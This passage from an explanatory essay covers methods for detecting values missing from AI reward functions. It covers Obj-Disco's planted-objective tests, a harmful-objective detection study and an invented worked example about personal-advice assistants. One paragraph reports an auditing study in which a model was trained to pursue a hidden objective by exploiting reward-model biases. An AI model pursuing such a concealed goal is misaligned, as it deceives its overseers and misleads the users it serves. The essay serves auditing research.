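Robots that learn from people face a similar problem. Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup can consider only the length of its path and its height above the table, and a person keeps pushing it away from a laptop. No combination of length and height makes sense of those pushes. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot should estimate its confidence along with the weights. In a common version of this model, the probability of a correction is proportional to

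e^(β × reward)

where β measures how well the reward explains what the person does. If β stays close to zero whatever weights the robot tries, a feature is probably missing. The robot can then ask the person to demonstrate that feature instead of learning the wrong lesson from the pushes.

Developers could apply the same idea to a reward with named dimensions by looking for prompts on which even the best weights fail to predict people's choices. Repeated labels would help rule out noise. Suppose that on questions about major life decisions, two people choosing independently agree 82% of the time. We would expect this if 90% of people preferred the same answer in each pair, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the best weights predict only 55% of those choices, people share some reason that the dimensions don't measure. If the two people agreed only half the time, we would expect poor predictions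 even with no dimension missing.

This method requires several people to label each pair. The reason they share may not be a value worth adding, since it could be a common bias toward confident answers. The method also works better for a reward with a few named dimensions than for a large reward model trained on choices, which is flexible enough to fit almost any choice, even for the wrong reason.

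### Planting an omission

A fair test of these methods would remove a known dimension from a reward, train a policy, and check whether the method identifies it. It should also include complete rewards, to count false alarms.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Obj-Disco could identify the objectives a reward contains by planting known ones. They built each reward from three equally weighted objectives, such as thoroughness, clarity and ethics, and gave Obj-Disco the scores without the objectives' names. They then trained a new policy on the objectives Obj-Disco found. This policy earned more than 90% of the true reward earned by a policy trained on the original objectives.

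That figure doesn't show how often Obj-Disco named each objective, and the paper reports no such rate. In the one example the paper prints, the first three objectives Obj-Disco found closely match the planted ones, and two more concern empathy and follow-up questions. The figure can also be high when a policy has learned little, because the calculation doesn't subtract the reward the model earned before training. If training raised the true reward from 0.7 to 0.8, a policy that had learned nothing would still score 87.5%.

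The safety case study is closer to a planted omission, because the reward model was trained for helpfulness while the prompts came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Each of the 34 trials tested whether the method listed a clearly harmful objective.

| Method | Trials that listed a harmful objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 of 34 (58.8%) |
| Obj-Disco choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives | 15 of 34 (44.1%) |
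| Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts | 11 of 34 (32.4%) |
| Proposing many objectives and filtering them | 7 of 34 (20.6%) |
| Asking for all the objectives at once | 0 of 34 |

A single run therefore misses the problem about 40% of the time. If runs are independent, at least one of three would find it 93% of the time. The advantage over the fixed list of 15 could easily be due to chance. The judge classified objectives as harmful using seven categories, including dangerous content, deception and sycophancy. None covers a gradual loss of users' skills, so the judge probably would not have flagged an objective that caused it.

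Chen and colleagues also tested a repair by replacing one harmful objective with its opposite and training the model on the revised list. Ten further runs of Obj-Disco listed no harmful objectives. If the problem had remained and each run had the same 58.8% chance of finding it, ten misses in a row would happen about once in 7,000 tries. The repair therefore probably worked, although the test changed both the objective and the training signal, which came from the revised list instead of the original reward model.

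In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a similar test with human auditors. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known biases in reward models, and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This test also required auditors to find an objective that was present rather than notice a missing one.

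The one recovery rate for a real omission in language models is for harmlessness, which is among the easiest values for a judge model to recognise. A better test would cover many values, including subtle ones. It would also need to be fairly large, because a method that identified 12 of 20 planted omissions could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, combines several of these methods. A company trains an assistant to give personal advice, rewarding accuracy, clarity, completeness and friendliness. It collects 500 prompts, each with one answer from before training and one from after. It shows the four criteria to one panel of three judges and asks the other panel only which answer would serve the user better.

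| | Uninformed panel prefers trained model | Uninformed panel prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Informed panel prefers trained model | 270 | 130 |
| Informed panel prefers untrained model | 20 | 80 |

The two panels disagree on 150 prompts (30%), split 130 to 20 between the two directions. A second uninformed panel disagrees with the first on only 12% of prompts, split evenly, so noise can't explain most of the disagreement between the original two panels.

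The analysts sort the uninformed judges' reasons on those 130 prompts. In 52 cases the judges complain that the trained model made a decision that belonged to the user, in 31 that it wrote too much, and in 22 that it made a mistake. The other 25 reasons fit no group. On the 270 prompts where both panels prefer the trained model, only 19 of the reasons mention decisions. The analysts therefore choose leaving decisions to the user as the candidate dimension.

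The analysts then run two quick checks. First, they rewrite 200 answers to set out options instead of choosing one. This changes the average reward by only 0.02, compared with 0.40 for a similar rewrite for clarity. Second, they find a correlation of −0.12 between leaving decisions to the user and the reward across 8,000 training answers. The reward therefore has no term that directly measures the candidate dimension, and its other terms tend to lower the score of answers that leave decisions to the user.

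Finally, the company runs a leave-in experiment, in which it trains the same model again with the candidate added to the reward. To check that any change isn't just from diluting the other four rewards, it also trains a version with an equally weighted reward for an unrelated quality, the use of examples. It trains each version with three random seeds and tests them on new prompts with different judges.

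| Version | Leaves decisions to the user | Accuracy | Panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 74% | – |
| Original reward | 38% | 82% | 30% |
| Unrelated reward added | 40% | 81% | 29% |
| Candidate reward added | 66% | 81% | 16% |

Adding the candidate raises the share of answers that leave decisions to the user by 28 points, which is the omission cost of the original reward on this measure. If results vary between seeds by about two points, as in the earlier example, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Disagreement between the panels also falls most of the way to the 12% that noise explains. If it had stayed at 30%, the company would have fixed a real gap in the reward, but not the one that caused the panels to disagree. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about length, the next candidate on the list.

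### Values that no judge or test can perceive

Both panels in this example read one reply at a time, so a slow loss of users' skills wouldn't make them disagree. It would never become a candidate, and the leave-in experiment would never test it.

Every method here has this limit, because each relies on some judge, test or choice to register the value. Combining methods helps only if at least one of them can detect what the others miss, and they often rely on the same judge. Obj-Disco, for example, by default uses one language model, GPT-4o-mini, both to propose objectives and to score them. If that model doesn't recognise a kind of harm, it won't propose an objective that describes it. Adding judges from other companies improves the chance of noticing an unusual fault in a single answer, but finding slow effects takes a study that follows users over time, like the one proposed for autonomy.
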